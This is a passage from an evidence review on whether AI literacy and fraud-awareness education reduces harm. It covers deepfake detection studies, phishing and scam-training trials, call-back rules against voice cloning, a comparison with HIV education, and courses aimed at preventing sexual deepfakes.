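Even without training, many people doubt real footage. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged videos of crises and labelled real footage as AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgments. Someone who dismisses a real video of a flood may stay at home when they should leave. People may be more likely to doubt real footage of someone they know less well. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants rejected 28% of genuine clips of less familiar people, compared with 10% of clips of familiar ones.

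Defenders of training reply that this scepticism comes from badly designed lessons. Students who see only fakes may learn to treat any odd detail as a sign of AI, although real photographs also contain blurred hands and compression distortions. Lessons could include real photographs like these and explain the flaws.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested deepfake training on 32 US government intelligence analysts. In a 30-minute session, an expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real images, and warned them against relying on any single clue. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 different ones straight after it. Half started with one set of images and half with the other.

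Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts called fewer real images fake. They put the improvement at 14 points on real images and only 4 on AI images. However, they calculated these figures by subtracting one group's improvement from the other's, which in this design measures how much easier one set of images was, not the effect of the training. Averaging the two groups' improvements cancels out the difference in difficulty. The table shows these averages, calculated from the rounded results of the published analysis.

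| Images | Analysts who started with set A | Analysts who started with set B | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | 8 points |

On these figures, the gain was closer to 5 or 6 points than to 9, and it came mostly from catching more fakes. Another analysis by Kamali and colleagues, which does average over both groups, supports this reading. It uses d′, which is Z(catch rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone who only becomes more suspicious raises both rates, so d′ changes little. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their shift towards calling images fake was slight and not significant.

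The result still supports the case for training, though less strongly than the published version. The analysts caught more fakes without becoming worse at recognising real images. The people who saw the illustrated tips in Geissler and colleagues' second experiment did not become worse at recognising real images either. But every analyst received the training, so practice on the first 40 images may explain part of the gain, and nobody tested the analysts again later to see whether it lasted.

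### When fakes are rare

False alarms matter more outside experiments, because most of what people watch is real. In most of these tests, at least half of the images or clips were fake. Suppose instead that 10 of the next 1,000 clips a woman sees are fake, and that she catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real clips. She will flag 6 fakes and 198 real clips, so about 2.9% of the clips she flags will be fake. If half the clips were fake, as in a test, 75% of the clips she flagged would be fake.

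Lewis and colleagues give a general formula, a version of Bayes' theorem, for the share of a viewer's flagged clips that are fake. It is *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all clips that are fake, *c* is the share of fakes the viewer flags, and *f* is the share of real clips the viewer flags.

If a lesson as good as the illustrated tips raises her catch rate to 73%, she flags an average of 7.3 fakes and the same 198 real clips. The share of flagged clips that are fake then rises only to about 3.6%. If the lesson also halves her false alarms, she flags 99 real clips and the share reaches about 6.9%. Cutting false alarms helps so much because real clips outnumber fakes 99 to 1.

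The higher catch rate is still useful because she now misses 2.7 fakes instead of 4, and one of the extra fakes she catches could have been dangerous. But even after the better lesson, 93% of the clips she flagged would be real, so she should treat her suspicion as a reason to check a clip, and check only those she might act on. A video of a famous investor promising to double her savings is much more likely to be fake than a video of a cat, so she can learn more from what the speaker asks her to do than from examining the image closely.

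### Clues that go out of date

The visual clues in these lessons are mistakes that AI image and video generators make. Developers have a strong reason to remove these mistakes, because customers want realistic pictures, and a forger can discard any attempt with an obvious flaw. Most of the examples in Geissler and colleagues' lessons came from DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. Bengio and colleagues compare images made from the same description of a university presentation by four generators released between 2022 and 2025. The newest generator's image is far more realistic than the oldest's.

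Experiments in 2026 suggest people now miss about half of AI-generated videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the videos from seven recent generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They recognised real videos about equally well in all three collections, between 73% and 76% of the time, so they missed more of the new fakes because they saw less evidence of fakery in them, not because they had become more trusting.

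Viewers caught only 25.2% of the fakes that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of real videos fake, so they apparently could not tell the two apart.

Age only partly explains the gap between the collections. The other two contained many face swaps and altered faces, while the new videos were generated from scratch. Detection also varied among the recent generators, and viewers caught about three-quarters of the videos from two of them. Sound might also help viewers spot fakes, since Bengio and colleagues report that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone.

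Other results from 2026 are similar. The reviewers of crisis videos caught 68.6% of AI videos from open-source generators, 52.9% from closed commercial ones, and 40.7% from one commercial system, Seedance 2.0. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists correctly identified 44.5% of AI clips and 66.9% of real ones. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that people classified 60% of videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and often mistook real scenes of nature for AI.

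None of these experiments trained the viewers, so a good lesson might have improved their scores. But learning to spot errors doesn't help with a clip that has none. Geissler and colleagues argue that lessons are easy to update as new kinds of error appear. Social media messages are easy to update, but it is harder for schools that revise their curriculum every few years, and people who took last year's course will not hear about the update. Old clues could even mislead them. For example, someone who learned to look for extra fingers may see a hand with five and conclude that the picture is real, although none of these experiments tested this.

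Software does not yet detect deepfakes reliably either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine existing detectors on the new videos. The best scored 69.7 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. Retraining that detector on videos from one new generator helped it detect videos from several others, but retraining it on videos from a different generator lowered its average score.

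### Checking the source

Checking where a video or picture came from may be a more durable skill, because it does not depend on how realistic the fake looks. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when an AI-generated image on social media appeared to show serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, England, after a small earthquake. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge. The inspection delayed 32 services, but it would have given the right answer however convincing the image was.

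Ordinary viewers can look for the first account that posted a clip, or check whether a news organisation they trust has reported the event. Calling a relative back on a known number works the same way against a cloned voice. Lewis and colleagues also conclude that people will have to rely on outside sources to authenticate videos, but warn that many may reject those sources as politically biased.

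There is little evidence yet that lessons in checking sources work better or last longer. Most detection experiments cannot test this, because they showed people a clip or an image on its own and asked how it looked. Geissler and colleagues even excluded people who failed their honesty checks, one of which asked whether they had looked up any of the images online. Searching can also make people more likely to believe a false story, as it sometimes did in research by Aslett and others that Kamali and colleagues cite. Checking takes time too, and someone who flags 200 clips in every 1,000 will not look up all of them.

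## Does awareness training prevent fraud?

Workplace training makes staff only slightly less likely to click on simulated scam emails. Some programmes for the public have done better. In Uganda, people who were offered a 20-minute telephone game about scams were less likely to report months later that they had lost money to fraud. No trial seems to have tested whether training protects people from cloned voices.

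Fraud is the best test case for this kind of teaching because other people can observe when someone falls for it. When someone clicks a link, reads out a code or sends money, an email system or a bank records it whether or not they admit it. Researchers can also stage a harmless scam and count who falls for it, whereas an HIV trial can't stage a harmless infection. Fraudsters keep records too, and the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) describes research based on databases that US postal inspectors seized from them. Official figures on losses are less complete because victims are often too ashamed to report the fraud.

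### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The 19,789 employees in the study, including doctors, nurses and administrators, received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023.

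The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. In four groups, anyone who clicked on an email saw a training page, either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each came in a generic version and a version about the email they had just clicked on. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message. The researchers also varied the order of the emails within every group, so that no group could do better just by receiving easier ones.

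The table shows the results. The click rates are averages of the published rates for the ten emails in the trial, with each email counting equally.

| Group | Clicked | Median time on training page | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 13.8% | – | – |
| Static page, generic | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static page about the email | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
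| Exercise, generic | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Exercise about the email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.905, 0.863–0.950). The four kinds of training did about equally well. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy.

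Most people who were shown a training page barely looked at it. More than a third closed it at once, and over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Many others never saw a page, because only people who clicked received one. Fewer than 10% of staff clicked in the first month, so more than 90% of the groups assigned to training had received none at the start of the second. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The effect on people who saw a page was therefore probably larger than 1.7 points. But an employer deciding whether to buy the programme needs the 1.7-point figure, because it measures the effect on the whole staff.

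People who had finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who had seen an exercise but not finished one. In contrast, each additional static page a person finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues take this difference as some evidence that the exercises taught people something, since careful employees would presumably finish both kinds. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing an exercise means answering every question, while finishing a static page only takes pressing a button at the bottom. The people who finished exercises may therefore have been unusually careful.

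All staff also had to take an annual online security course. People who had just taken it clicked no less than people who had taken it ten months earlier, which is evidence against a temporary benefit. This comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit, because no staff were exempt from the course.

On these averages, about 138 of 1,000 employees would fall for a phishing email without the programme, and 120 with it. That reduction would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one password. The same reduction would prevent more harm among pensioners receiving scam calls, because each person who hangs up keeps their own savings.

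Clicking on a phishing email also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered a password in response to only 3.0% of those that asked for one.

### Why other studies found larger effects

Companies that sell training report much better results. The training firm KnowBe4 says the share of employees likely to fall for an attack drops from about a third to 19% after three months (ITPro, *Employee phishing training is working*). *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a field study, reports a 52% drop within six to eight months.

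Both figures describe change over time, which is a poor guide to what training achieves because results also depend on the email and the time of year. In the untrained group in San Diego, 31.0% clicked on the email about holiday policy and 1.6% on the one about the Outlook account. A company that sent the first email and later the second could report a 95% drop in its click rate without training anyone. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, unsafe responses fell to 3.1% in the summer, when many employees were on holiday and ignored their email.

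Comparing trained and untrained employees in ordinary company records makes training look worse than it is, because clicking is what triggers the training. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the page explained how the email had played on people's emotions or told them how to report it.

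Other randomised trials had results closer to those of the San Diego trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked on a phishing email made them more likely to fall for later ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and others, 2024) found a small benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that employees who only received an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. The training may have helped mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

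If people ignore voluntary training, an employer could make it compulsory. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. Trained staff watched video lectures and took a quiz, and half of them also did interactive exercises. Within three months, each employee received one simulated phishing email. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked on or reported the email. But only 462 of the 12,511 employees were in the untrained group, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

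Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by 1.02 standard deviations, a very large effect. The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so there may be no effect. Some of the behaviour was self-reported, according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so the effect on observed behaviour may be smaller. Many of the encouraging studies also took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on material that a busy nurse might close in seconds.

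A workplace can still benefit from the few employees who notice a scam. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. In 36% to 55% of the comparisons that Rozema and Davis made, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. The training they tested did not increase reporting either, but a clear "report" button and a security team that reacts quickly may work even if most staff are not trained.

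### Scam lessons for the public

Trials with the public have measured three kinds of outcome: whether people recognise a scam on a screen, how they respond to a staged one, and whether they lose money.

*Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of recognition. It showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 text messages, of which eight were scams and four were genuine messages from banks or telephone companies. After the first six, half of the participants saw the tips that Kenyan companies commonly give, such as to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. These participants then caught more scams but also mistook more genuine messages for scams, so their ability to tell the two apart did not significantly improve, although they became more confident. Paying people for correct answers made no difference, which suggests that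 lack of effort was not the problem.

The test came right after the tips, so it cannot show how long the extra caution lasted. But the results reveal a downside that counting only detected scams would have missed, since a customer who has learned to be more cautious may ignore a real warning from her bank and lose money.

A lesson about investment fraud had a more useful effect, at least on what people said they would do. In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) gave some American adults a three-minute video or a short text about fraudsters' techniques. Everyone then considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. People who had seen either lesson were less interested in the fraudulent ones. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reports that the effect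 faded but was still detectable after six months among people who received a reminder halfway through. The investments were described in a survey with no money at stake, and investors may find a persuasive salesman harder to refuse.

Experiments with staged scams come closer to real life. Jensen and colleagues describe an American experiment from 2003 in which volunteers telephoned 119 people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call lists. The volunteers warned some of them about telephone fraud and asked the others questions about television. Within five days, another caller gave them all a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less likely to fall for it.

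The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* also describes a larger trial, which used the same approach with 895 past victims and waited two or four weeks before the staged call. Some had been warned about the type of scam used in that call, and others about a different type. Both warnings reduced susceptibility. The warning about the same type produced more outright refusals, but its effect seemed to weaken with time, while the effect of the other warning did not. This is good evidence of transfer, since people used advice about one scam to resist another. But a month is a short time, and a personal call to warn a known victim is very different from a poster in a bank.

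The US Postal Inspection Service has since tried letters, which are cheaper than calls. It took part in a trial that randomly assigned the addresses of older mail-fraud victims to receive warnings or nothing. One version of the warning was a single letter telling people that they had paid money in response to a scam and might be targeted again. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (2024) reports that people who received warnings were less likely to become victims again. The trial therefore measured harm, which none of the recognition tests did. The letters also had an advantage over general campaigns, because the recipients had already been scammed and could hardly believe that scams only happen to other people.

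### A telephone game in Uganda

The largest trial of scam education involved about 27,000 users of mobile money, a service for saving and sending money by phone. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, tested an audio story about a couple with a small business who receive calls from fraudsters. Listeners pressed keys to choose what the couple should do and heard what happened next. The story worked on the most basic phones and required no reading.

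The game taught one routine, "stop, check, act". Players learned to pause when a caller pressed them to hurry, check with a person or organisation they already trusted, and then refuse or report the request. People offered the game also received text messages afterwards summarising its advice. About 73% of them completed the game.

The following results come from *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that helped run the trial. The survey took place six to nine months after the game.

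| What people reported | Comparison group | Game group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Shared their phone, SIM card or PIN | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| Saved money through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |

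The game reduced the number of people who lost money over six months by about 14 per 1,000. The reduction was larger among women, so men must have benefited less than average. The game does not seem to have frightened people away from mobile money, since more of them used it to save. They are therefore unlikely to have avoided fraud simply by distrusting everything.

The main weakness is that people reported their own losses. Someone who has practised resisting fraudsters may be embarrassed to admit being fooled by one, a bias that may also have affected the HIV surveys. But the game also taught people to report fraud, which could make them more open about it. Independent records from Uganda's communications regulator confirm that some people acted on this advice, since complaints about fraud rose by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%. The records don't show whether fewer people lost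 money.

Bird and Mazer also say that trained users lost 20% less money. That figure matches the relative fall in the share of people reporting any loss (from 7.1% to 5.7%), and it is unclear whether the total amount lost fell as much.

The researchers argue that practice made the difference, because text messages had no significant effect on people who had not played the game. But the comparison is uneven, because the game group received seven messages, while the untrained people who were sent any received only two, according to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*.

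The estimated return also leaves out payments to players. Bird and Mazer calculate that offering the game to 11.4 million Ugandans would save them $3.5 to $4.5 million a year and cost about $30,000 if telephone companies carried the calls free. But people in the trial earned about $0.54 for completing both levels. Paying that amount to 73% of 11.4 million people would cost about $4.5 million, which would cancel out the first year's savings. The game might attract enough players without payment, since more than half of those who finished it played again, but the trial did not test that.

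### Calling back and family passwords

Voice cloning makes the choice between teaching clues and teaching rules more urgent. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of recorded speech was enough for an 85% match to the speaker's voice, and argues that a familiar voice is no longer enough to prove identity. Lessons in recognising synthetic speech will probably become outdated as quickly as lessons in recognising fake images.

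Calling back on a known number works equally well however good the imitation is, and a false alarm does much less harm. If a woman wrongly decides that her son's voice is artificial and ignores him, he gets no help, whereas calling him back delays the help by only a minute.

A family password is useful when calling back fails, for example because the relative really has lost his phone. But people can forget it or reveal it to a persuasive caller. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people in the United States, one participant said that a neighbour had lost $15,000 to callers using an AI-generated voice. The participant's family then agreed on code words. The story shows that people can think of this protection themselves, but not how often it works.

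Searches found no trials of these rules against cloned voices or faked video calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used telephone-scam scripts to test whether people could tell synthetic voices from human ones, but it did not test whether any training helped them.

One study has tested call-back advice using a bank's own fraud records. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message to its online customers over 40, telling them to end any call that asked for their personal information or login code and to ring the bank on a number it supplied. Jensen and colleagues compared customers above and below the age limit, before and after the message, and found no significant effect on fraud. The test was relevant because criminals had obtained login details by telephone in 149 of the study's 247 cases.

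But the study tested whether sending the advice prevented fraud, not whether following it did. The bank did not choose recipients at random, many may not have read the message, and with so few cases the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. The message may also have undermined itself because, as one of the bank's fraud experts observed, it is odd for a bank to tell its customers not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

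Customers who did read the bank's advice may not have remembered it when they needed it. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* reports an experiment in which a warning about manipulation helped people see through a misleading advertisement only if they were thinking carefully about it. When the advertisement appealed to their emotions, they tended to forget the warning. A parent who hears a child crying on the phone would find it much harder to remember a bank's advice.

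That supports practising a rule until it becomes a habit, and the Ugandan game is the best evidence that this can work. The Kenyan tips taught people to look for clues and mostly made them more suspicious, while the Ugandan game taught them a routine for checking and seems to have reduced losses. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tips took about a minute and the game about 20, and the Kenyan trial measured recognition while participants in the Ugandan trial were asked about money. A fair test would give two groups equally long lessons, one in spotting fakes and one in calling back, and then phone both groups months later with a staged scam.

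## How far does the comparison between HIV education and AI literacy hold?

The comparison is a good reason to distrust any course whose only evidence is a rise in test scores. But a pensioner checking whether a phone call is genuine doesn't face some of the obstacles that Tanzanian pupils faced, so a course on fraud could succeed where theirs failed. Sexual deepfakes are a harder problem for education than HIV, because the person at risk can do almost nothing to prevent them.

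A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. School HIV education raised knowledge.
2. Infection did not fall.
3. The causes of that failure are general, and apply to most teaching that aims to prevent harm.
4. AI literacy education shares those causes.
5. AI literacy education will therefore raise scores without reducing harm.

### What the HIV trials established

The claim about knowledge is true of Tanzania and Zimbabwe, although the scripted lessons in South Africa added nothing. But the Tanzanian survey tested very basic knowledge. Doyle and colleagues list its three questions on how HIV spreads, which asked whether people can catch it through sex, whether they can catch it by sharing a plate of food with someone who has it, and whether a person who looks strong and healthy can have it. A girl could answer all three correctly and still not know what to do when an older man offered her money.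 The trials are therefore better evidence about teaching facts than about teaching people how to act.

The claim about infection is also well supported for HIV itself. *The need to promote behaviour change at the cultural level* counts seven trials of sexual health programmes that measured HIV, and none of the programmes reduced it. Only Stepping Stones, the longer South African course, reduced herpes. Jewkes attributes its success to practice in critical thinking and communication, but she adapted the course and so has an interest in it, and one success among seven trials could be luck. Still, the short talks in Kenya and Botswana also seem to have reduced pregnancy, which suggests that some teaching about HIV can change behaviour.

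### Is the failure general?

The best evidence that the problem extends beyond HIV comes from *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024), a review of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, on subjects from recycling to vaccination. Among programmes that try to change individuals, those that teach knowledge had the least effect on behaviour, those that let people practise the behaviour and get feedback had more, and those that build habits had the most. Among programmes that try to change people's circumstances, threats of punishment had the least effect and making the behaviour easier had the most.

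Teaching knowledge had tiny effects on behaviour. Education about climate change improved behaviour by 0.09 standard deviations. In an unpublished analysis of vaccination programmes, neither giving people information (odds ratio 1.04) nor correcting misinformation (0.94) increased vaccination.

Financial literacy is closer than HIV education to the subject of fraud. Its correlation with sensible financial behaviour was 0.29, but only 0.09 when researchers measured literacy first and behaviour later. Some of the larger correlation may arise because people learn about money by managing it. Surveys in which AI-literate people use AI more carefully could mislead in the same way.

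These averages cover very different courses and behaviours, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Albarracín and colleagues also suggest that knowledge may have little effect because it is often barely relevant to the behaviour. Facts about alcohol, for instance, may not matter to someone who drinks because their friends do. *Nuancing “Knowledge” as a Target for Behavior Change Interventions* argues that people need to know what the recommended behaviour is, although this is often not enough. The Kenyan talk gave girls a fact that was relevant to a choice they were already making, and it had much better results than the official curriculum.

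The evidence therefore suggests that knowledge tends not to reduce harm when it has little bearing on people's decisions or when they cannot act on it. Only some AI literacy courses have these weaknesses, so the evidence does not justify pessimism about all of them.

### What the two kinds of teaching share

HIV education and AI literacy both ask people to make an effort now for a benefit they may never notice. HIV takes years to cause symptoms, and young people in the Tanzanian villages were more concerned with getting food, water and soap. An accountant who checks a chatbot's figures and finds them correct sees no benefit from checking. If she stops, she may never discover the errors she missed. Fraud victims usually find out sooner, but someone who hangs up on a suspicious caller may never know whether they avoided a loss.

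In both cases people also have to resist pressure in the moment. Tanzanian boys faced ridicule if they had not had sex, and girls could lose a gift by insisting on a condom. Fraudsters create pressure on purpose, for example by saying that the money must arrive within the hour.

Many teachers in both fields have had little preparation. Those in rural Tanzania were often poorly educated themselves, and Jewkes points out that they had only short training in unfamiliar methods. In the United States, many educators know little about the risks of deepfakes, according to new data reported by Banerji (2026) in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*.

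*Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda, 2026) found similar gaps in interviews with six teachers and four girls. One principal said that people overestimated young people's skill with AI, then described several cases at his own school in which pupils' faces had appeared on pornographic images. He seems not to have realised how little skill this takes. The girls thought of AI mainly as ChatGPT, which they used for schoolwork. The study was very small, but the girls belonged to the student advisory group of a sexual violence charity, so most pupils probably know even less.

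Finally, evaluators in both fields often use easy tests instead of measuring the outcomes that matter. The Tanzanian researchers also tested blood, but in most deepfake studies, researchers only ask people to judge images on a screen.

### Why checking can be easier than safer sex

Using a condom requires a partner's agreement, but calling a bank back doesn't. A customer can ring the number on her card in private in a few minutes, and her friends are unlikely to think less of her for it. An employee can check a chatbot's claim against the original document without asking permission. The more successful HIV programmes offered usable choices of this kind.

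Checking is sometimes harder. A junior clerk may worry about annoying her director if she delays a payment he seems to have ordered. Checking can also take too long. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a 300-page document would have to read most of it to be sure the summary left out nothing important, and would save very little time.

### Opponents who adapt

HIV still spreads in the ways pupils learned about in 1999, but fraudsters can change their methods when a trick stops working. If customers learn never to reveal a PIN, a criminal can ask them to move their savings to a "safe account" instead. A lesson might therefore work in a trial, which reaches too few people for criminals to notice, but become less effective once a whole country has learned it.

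AI also changes between the lesson and the moment when someone needs to use what they learned. Visual clues to deepfakes are already disappearing. The Informed Health Choices lessons kept about 77% of their effect after a year. If a course on deepfake clues lasted as well, but half of the clues no longer worked, less than 40% of the original benefit would remain (0.77 × 0.5), assuming all the clues had been equally useful.

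Lessons on over-reliance can go out of date in the opposite way. A pupil who learns that chatbots are bad at arithmetic may keep rejecting correct answers long after the models have improved. The rule about calling back should last longer.

AI literacy courses also often get less attention from learners than HIV lessons do. The Tanzanian and Kenyan pupils had their lessons in person in a classroom, while many of the hospital staff in San Diego closed their training page almost immediately.

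The pessimist's conclusion is therefore most convincing for general lessons on how AI works, especially when the only evidence is a test, and least convincing for fraud courses in which people practise a routine. The telephone game in Uganda is direct evidence against it, although the losses were self-reported. The workshop in the French school is another exception, because it changed pupils' behaviour more than their questionnaire scores, which is the opposite of what the pessimist would expect.

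### Who has to act

A lesson can prevent a harm only if it reaches people able to prevent it, and those people are different for each of the four main harms.

| Harm | Who can prevent it | What teaching the person at risk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The person who gets the call or message, and the bank that handles the payment | Give them a check to make before paying |
| Political deception | Voters, and people who pass stories on | Improve their own judgement, but not other people's |
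| Over-reliance | The person using the AI, and the employer who decides how much time they have to check | Help users check answers, but not a patient whose doctor fails to check |
| Sexual deepfakes | The people who make and share them, and the companies that supply the tools | Help them get support and ask for the images' removal afterwards |

Fraud is the most promising case for AI literacy education because people who learn to check for it usually protect their own money. With political deception, most of the benefit goes to other people. A voter who recognises a fake video is still governed by whoever everyone else elects, so she has little personal reason to spend ten minutes checking it. Kenyan families faced a similar choice over whether to pay for worm treatment that mostly protected their neighbours.

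Over-reliance can resemble either case. A student who copies a wrong answer loses marks herself, so she has good reason to learn to check, but when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the patient suffers most. A course for doctors could still work, but it would have to overcome time pressure as well as ignorance.

### Why victims cannot prevent sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual deepfake takes a picture of someone and a tool. The person in the picture has no control over the tool or the maker, and very little over the picture. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* points out that anyone can become a target, even if they have never shared an intimate image.

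For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. One woman had a friendly video call with someone she had met on Facebook, then received fake sexual images of herself and a demand for money. A man ended a video call when the other person tried to involve him in sexual activity. The blackmailer then made a fake nude from a shirtless photo on the man's Facebook page and sent it to one of his friends. Advice never to send nude pictures would not have protected either of them. A lesson in spotting fakes would not have protected them either, because victims already know that the image is fake.

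The girls in Tanzania had a similar problem, because their lessons taught them to refuse older men, who were not in the classroom. But a girl could sometimes refuse, whereas someone can make a deepfake without its victim ever knowing.

Teaching possible victims is still worthwhile, because it can limit the damage. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires social media companies to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request, according to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A pupil who knows this can act quickly. But School of Sexuality Education warns in *Tackling the rise of deepfake use among young people* (2025) that advice to avoid technology can make young people ashamed and less likely to ask for help.

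Some lessons focus on possible victims. *Effectiveness of a school-based educational video intervention* tested six videos about online sexual violence with 69 Indonesian girls. The girls who watched them gained knowledge and awareness, but their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. Teaching the girls more effectively could not have stopped a boy at their school from using a nudify app.

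In February 2026, the PSHE Association announced lesson plans on deepfakes for all schools, with support from the British government (*New deepfake lessons to help safeguard children against AI-generated sexual imagery*, 2026). Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, welcomed them as a way to help pupils who "could become a victim" (quoted in the PSHE Association's *Digital deception*).

### Why people make them

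A course that aims to prevent sexual deepfakes has to change the behaviour of people who might make or share them. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which about 8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share altered sexual images of someone. In Spain, *AI Altered Explicit Imagery Abuse* (Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) surveyed 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 and found that men were more likely than women to have done so.

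According to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, people in another survey most often said they had made the images to experiment with the technology or to show off. The perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons, and some also wanted revenge on a former partner. These interviewees were adults with an average age of 37, so their accounts are only a rough guide to teenagers.

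People with these different motives need different lessons. Someone who is merely curious may stop once he understands what the image would do to the person in it. Someone who wants revenge already intends to cause harm, and one man said he had known that his images might hurt his former partner. If someone wants to show off, teaching his friends may work better. Another man recalled that his friends admired his fakes and that nobody told him not to send them.

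### Courses for possible makers

Researchers at University College Cork in Ireland have designed a course for people who might make, share or watch sexual deepfakes. It takes about ten minutes and uses three short stories to encourage empathy with victims. It also challenges six common myths, including the beliefs that the images do harm only if viewers think they are real and that public figures are fair targets (University College Cork, *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images*, 2026).

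*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments with 1,628 people, including groups in which this kind of abuse is more common. The course weakened belief in the myths and partly reduced people's intentions to watch, share or create such images. The drop in intention to watch them was still detectable one week to one month later.

This is the most relevant evidence so far, but the university's headline overstates it. The experiments measured what people believed and said they would do, not whether they made or watched fewer deepfakes. People who have just read about a victim's distress are unlikely to tell a researcher that they plan to cause more distress. The lasting effect on watching deepfakes also matters less than an effect on making them would, although a smaller audience might discourage people who make deepfakes to show off.

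Some evidence suggests that attitudes are the right target. Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* describes a survey of 213 heterosexual men that measured their attitudes, personality and willingness to make deepfake pornography. But a survey cannot show that changing a man's attitudes would change what he does.

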